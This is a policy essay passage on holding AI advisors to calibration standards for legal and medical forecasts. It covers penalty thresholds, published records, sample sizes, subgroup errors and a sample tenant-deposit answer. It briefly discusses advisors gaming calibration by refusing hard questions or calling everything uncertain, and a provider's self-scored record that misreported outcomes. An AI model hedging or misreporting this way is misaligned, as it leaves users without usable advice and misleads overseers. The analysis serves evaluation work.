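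These systems answer clearly worded questions that resolve within months, so their developers can find errors and correct them. A provider that never learns how its users' lawsuits end can't do that. Matching the best forecasters is therefore a reasonable target for advice on whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, for example. For advice about a trial several years away, a provider could adopt the same target but could not show that it had met it.

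### Setting the limit by the harm

The permitted error could depend on what is at stake, since an error of ten percentage points matters more in a lawsuit over a house than in one over a bicycle. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, proposes something close to this for testing language models. Each question would come with a confidence threshold, t, below which the model should not answer, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. The penalty would be the three points described earlier at a threshold of 75%, and nine points at 90%.

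Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often when the threshold rose, but not often enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four would have scored higher by never answering. Having the model answer twice, then abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent, helped at every penalty.

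Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that some smaller models, including versions of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, hardly respond to the confidence threshold. At a 75% threshold, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased. A regulator who saw only the 91% figure might think the models were abstaining because they were not confident enough to answer, when they were mostly responding to the wording of the instruction.

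Requiring a minimum confidence before answering also works better for questions of fact than for predictions. A doctor who is only 30% sure of a drug dose should look it up. A lawyer who thinks a client has a 30% chance of winning should tell her so, because that figure may persuade her to settle. For forecasts, it makes more sense to limit how far the stated probability may be from the true probability.

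The example of the $60,000 offer for a $100,000 claim shows how such a limit could work. The client should go to trial only if her chance of winning is above 70%. Suppose many clients face the same choice, their true chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the advisor's probabilities are all too high by e. The only clients who choose wrongly are those whose true chance is below 70% by less than e. A client just below 70% loses almost nothing by going to trial, while one at the bottom of that range loses e × $100,000 on average. Spread over all the clients, the average loss is:

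Average loss = ½ × e² × $100,000

| Advisor's overconfidence | Average loss per client |
|---|---|
| 18 points | $1,620 |
| 10 points | $500 |
| 5 points | $125 |
| 2 points | $20 |

Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. We can also turn the formula round to find the largest error that keeps the average loss within a chosen amount:

Largest error = √(2 × permitted loss / size of the claim)

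If the permitted loss is $125 per client, the advisor can be wrong by up to 16 percentage points on $10,000 claims, 5 on $100,000 claims and 1.6 on $1 million claims. These limits are probably too generous, because defendants tend to offer roughly what they think a claim is worth, which puts more clients close to the borderline than the formula assumes.

Someone still has to choose the permitted loss, and harms such as an unnecessary operation are hard to quantify. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls penalties based on real harms ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the use and the users. A regulator could set a few broad limits, such as 10 points for minor disputes and 5 for decisions about someone's home or health, rather than quantify the harm in every case.

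### Publishing the record and letting users judge

Another option is to require providers to publish how well calibrated their systems are on each kind of advice, without setting a limit. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a public set of tests that would score AI systems' probabilities across many subjects, with regular rankings of the major systems. It predicts that most people will never look at the results, which are intended for journalists and others who will.

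England did something similar in June 2013, when the National Health Service began publishing the death rates of individual surgeons' patients. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how often these figures would expose a dangerous surgeon. The typical colon cancer surgeon had 55 operations on record, and 3% of colon cancer surgery patients died within 90 days. With that many operations, a surgeon whose patients died at three times that rate had only about a 20% chance of being detected. Detecting 90% of such surgeons would take more than 200 operations each. Across six types of surgery, the figures for all but one surgeon were judged acceptable.

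Few patients seem to have used the figures. Heart surgeons interviewed for *Professional autonomy and surveillance* said hardly any patients wanted to discuss them, although one surgeon thought patients were reassured that surgeons were willing to publish. If AI users react the same way, a provider could gain trust by publishing a record even if nobody reads it or it is too short to reveal anything.

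A provider that scores itself can also make mistakes. World Monitor (2026) published a scorecard of its own forecasts in July, then announced in October that the figures were unreliable. An audit had found that World Monitor recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some at a different probability from the one it first published.

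Outside checks would help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is mainly about safety and security, recommends that AI companies publish specific claims that credible auditors have assessed. *AI as IA* (2025) suggests certifying AI advisors much as human ones are, though presumably on a voluntary basis. *Truthful AI* (2021) called for trial schemes to certify that AI systems are truthful. If certification is voluntary, the providers with the worst records have the least reason to apply.

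Published records are still necessary, because nobody can enforce the other standards without them. But users should not have to check the records themselves. The main readers should be regulators, hospitals, insurers and legal aid organisations, which can compare the records with a limit and refuse to use systems that exceed it.

### How many results a test needs

Suppose a regulator wants to distinguish an advisor whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time from one whose 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time. It accepts a 5% risk of wrongly failing the calibrated advisor and wants an 80% chance of catching the overconfident one. The number of resolved forecasts it needs, meaning forecasts whose outcome is known, is:

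n = (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 137

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. The two square roots measure how much luck affects each advisor's results. With the 64 forecasts in the earlier lawyer example, the regulator would catch the overconfident advisor only about half the time.

The number rises quickly as the error gets smaller:

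| How often the 80% forecasts really come true | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 36 |
| 70% | 137 |
| 75% | 528 |
| 78% | about 3,200 |

A lawyer who makes five 80% forecasts a year would need about 27 years to make 137. An AI service could make that many in a day, but it would need to find out whether each one came true. The forecasts would also need to be largely independent, because 137 forecasts that all depend on the same court ruling provide little more evidence than one.

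Medical researchers use similar numbers when testing formulas that predict patients' risks. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 patients who have the predicted outcome, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a rule of thumb that also requires 100 patients without that outcome. For forecasts of 80%, that means about 500 cases, because only one in five should fail to come true.

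A calibration test that relies on users to report outcomes could give the wrong result. Suppose clients who are told they have an 80% chance of winning win 70% of the time, and winners are twice as likely as losers to report back. Of every 100 such clients, 70 win and 30 lose, so wins make up (2 × 70)/(2 × 70 + 30), or 82%, of reported cases. The overconfident advisor looks slightly underconfident, and collecting more reports won't help. A better method is to pick a few hundred cases at random and trace every one, using court records or follow-up calls.

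An AI provider may also replace its model twice before it learns how the lawsuits it forecast in 2026 ended. It could test a new model on closed cases, using each file as it stood on the day of the original forecast, as long as the model didn't already know the results and couldn't look them up. The cases would also need to be recent enough to reflect current law.

### Can a calibrated advisor be useless or evasive?

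The lawyer who quotes the base rate to everyone is calibrated, but *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) describes such forecasters as useless for decisions that should depend on the case. Suppose half of the clients with the $60,000 offer have a 90% chance of winning and half have 30%. An advisor who tells all of them 60% is calibrated, and they all settle. An advisor who can separate the two groups sends the strong cases to trial, where they are worth $80,000 each on average after costs. That adds $20,000 for each strong case, or an average of $10,000 per client.

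The uninformative advisor doesn't mislead anyone, though. If 60% of the people who hear "60%" win, a client who knows nothing else has no better figure to act on. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) makes the general point that calibration supports good decisions but does not guarantee informative predictions. A standard should therefore require both a small calibration error and a better Brier score than predicting the base rate would get on the same cases.

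A calibration target can also encourage hedging. An advisor can keep a clean record by answering only easy questions, or by calling every case "uncertain" so that no result can prove it wrong. Forethought would penalize hedging that hides what a system is committing to.

A fair way to score refusals is to treat each as a forecast of the base rate. An advisor then improves its score by answering whenever it knows something useful about the case, but not by refusing. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did something similar in ConfidenceBench, where they scored a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have inflated the scores of models that refused the hardest questions.

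The published record should also include the share of questions the system answered. Without that figure, readers can't tell a careful advisor from one that rarely helps.

### Errors that averages hide

Suppose an AI system's 80% forecasts come true 90% of the time for tenants and 70% of the time for employees. If it advises equal numbers of each, its 80% forecasts will look perfectly calibrated overall, even though they mislead both groups. ConfidenceBench found errors in opposite directions in a real model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident when asked about physical arrangements or words in famous books but slightly underconfident on practically unknowable questions.

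The remedy is to test each kind of advice and each important group of users separately, which takes many more results. With 20 groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, a perfectly calibrated system would fail for one group on average. A stricter test would keep the overall risk near 5%, but the regulator would need about 255 forecasts per group instead of 137, or 5,100 in all. A large AI service could supply that many. But no test can cover every combination of age, illness, state and type of claim, so a good record for a group doesn't prove that the advice suits each person in it.

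A correction that works for one kind of question may also fail on another. Moon adjusted the models' probabilities using one set of trivia questions, then used the adjusted probabilities to decide when the models should answer questions from a different set. At the 75% threshold, this worked less well than offering the models "I abstain" as an answer.

### Outcomes that nobody learns or that the advice changes

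Some outcomes remain unknown. Parties settle in secret, patients recover before anyone confirms the diagnosis, and people drop claims that might have succeeded. Scoring predictions of intermediate events, such as an early ruling, only partly makes up for these missing outcomes.

Researchers can also detect some miscalibration without knowing any outcomes, by looking for contradictions in a system's answers. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) takes this approach. For example, a tester could ask an AI system for a tenant's chance of winning and, in a separate conversation, for the landlord's chance of winning the same case. If the answers average 70% and 50% over many cases that one side must win, they add up to 120% instead of 100%, so together they are 20 points too high. But a system that gives 90% and 10% when the true chances are 60% and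 40% would pass, so passing doesn't prove that a system is well calibrated.

Advice can also make a forecast look accurate by changing what the user does. If an AI system gives a legal claim a 20% chance of winning and the user drops it, a careless scorer will count the absence of a win as a success for the forecast. Forecasting the chance of winning if the user sues avoids this mistake, but people who sue after hearing 20% may have stronger cases than the system's information suggests, which would make its forecasts look too low.

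A provider could reduce this problem by having the system record, but not show, a probability for some users who asked only for general information. The number then could not affect their decisions. The provider should not hide the probability from people who asked for their chances, because they need that advice.

### When to give a number, a reason or no estimate

A well-calibrated probability helps only if the user receives it in a form she can use. The following rules are a proposal based on the evidence about advisors and their clients:

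| What to give | When |
|---|---|
| A single probability | The user has a decision to make, and the system has a checked record on this kind of question |
| A range | The answer is an amount or a length of time |
| A reason | A fact of the case moved the estimate well away from the base rate |
| A missing fact | The user could find it out, and it might change her best choice |
| No estimate | The system has neither a checked record nor a relevant base rate |

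A probability should refer to a definite event, such as "winning the full amount if you sue", and be no more precise than the record allows. Even after 137 forecasts at 80%, luck alone typically moves the success rate by about three points, so a record of that size is too small to distinguish 83% from 80%. Simple facts usually need no number. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a model saying it is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

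When an advisor gives a range for an amount or a length of time, it should say how often the range should contain the answer, for example "eight times in ten". A range of probabilities, such as "between 40% and 80%", is less useful than a single probability because the user doesn't know which figure to act on. If the range is wide because of one unknown fact, the advisor should name the fact and give the probability for each possibility.

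When an AI advisor gives its reasons, the user can correct its mistakes about her own case. But people become more confident when they read longer explanations, without getting better at spotting errors, so one or two facts that the user can check are more useful than a page of argument. *AI as IA*, by contrast, argues that an AI advisor should always provide a detailed justification.

When a user has nobody else to ask, an AI advisor should decline to give an estimate only as a last resort. If it does decline, it can still explain the rules, list the evidence the user needs and say who could give a better answer. When a wrong answer could do serious harm and a professional is available, it should refer the user to the professional even if it can give an estimate. It should not leave users to notice its limits themselves, because Marcoccia and colleagues found that people who can get an AI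 answer seldom choose to say "I don't know".

### A sample answer

Imagine that a tenant's landlord has kept her $2,000 deposit because of a stained carpet. She says the stain was there when she moved in. The landlord has offered her $900, and she asks an AI advisor whether to accept it or sue. Going to court costs $100, win or lose, and the court will award her either the whole deposit or nothing. With invented figures, a good answer might read:

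> From what you've described, you have about a 60% chance of getting the full $2,000 back if you sue, and a 40% chance of getting nothing and losing the $100 fee. That makes suing worth about $1,100 on average after the fee, a little more than the $900 offer. Before deciding, I would check whether you have dated photos or a signed report showing the stain when you moved in. With that evidence, your chance is about 80%, and I would turn down the offer. Without it, your chance is about 40%, and I would accept. A decision will probably take two to five months, as it does in about 80% of cases. I would also confirm the filing deadline with a local tenants' advice service, because missing it could end your claim. In 400 earlier deposit disputes where this AI service gave tenants a 60% chance and they sued, 58% won. An outside auditor checked the results.

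The three probabilities have to be consistent. If half of tenants in her position have the photos, her overall chance of winning is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%, or 60%. The answer should mention the photos because whether she has them changes what she should do. With them, suing is worth $1,500 on average, so she should sue. Without them, it is worth only $700, so she should take the $900. Spending a few minutes searching her phone before deciding therefore raises her average outcome from $1,100 to $1,200.

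The record of 400 cases supports the 60% figure, since luck would typically move the result by about 2.5 points. It does not show that the 80% and 40% figures are calibrated. To test those, the provider would have to record which tenants had the evidence and how their cases ended.

If the service had no record on deposit disputes and no base rate for them, it should leave out all three probabilities. It could still tell her that suing is worth more than the offer only if her chance of winning is above 50%, and that her case depends heavily on proving when the stain appeared. She could then take the photos and the landlord's offer to the tenants' advice service and ask whether her chance is above 50%.
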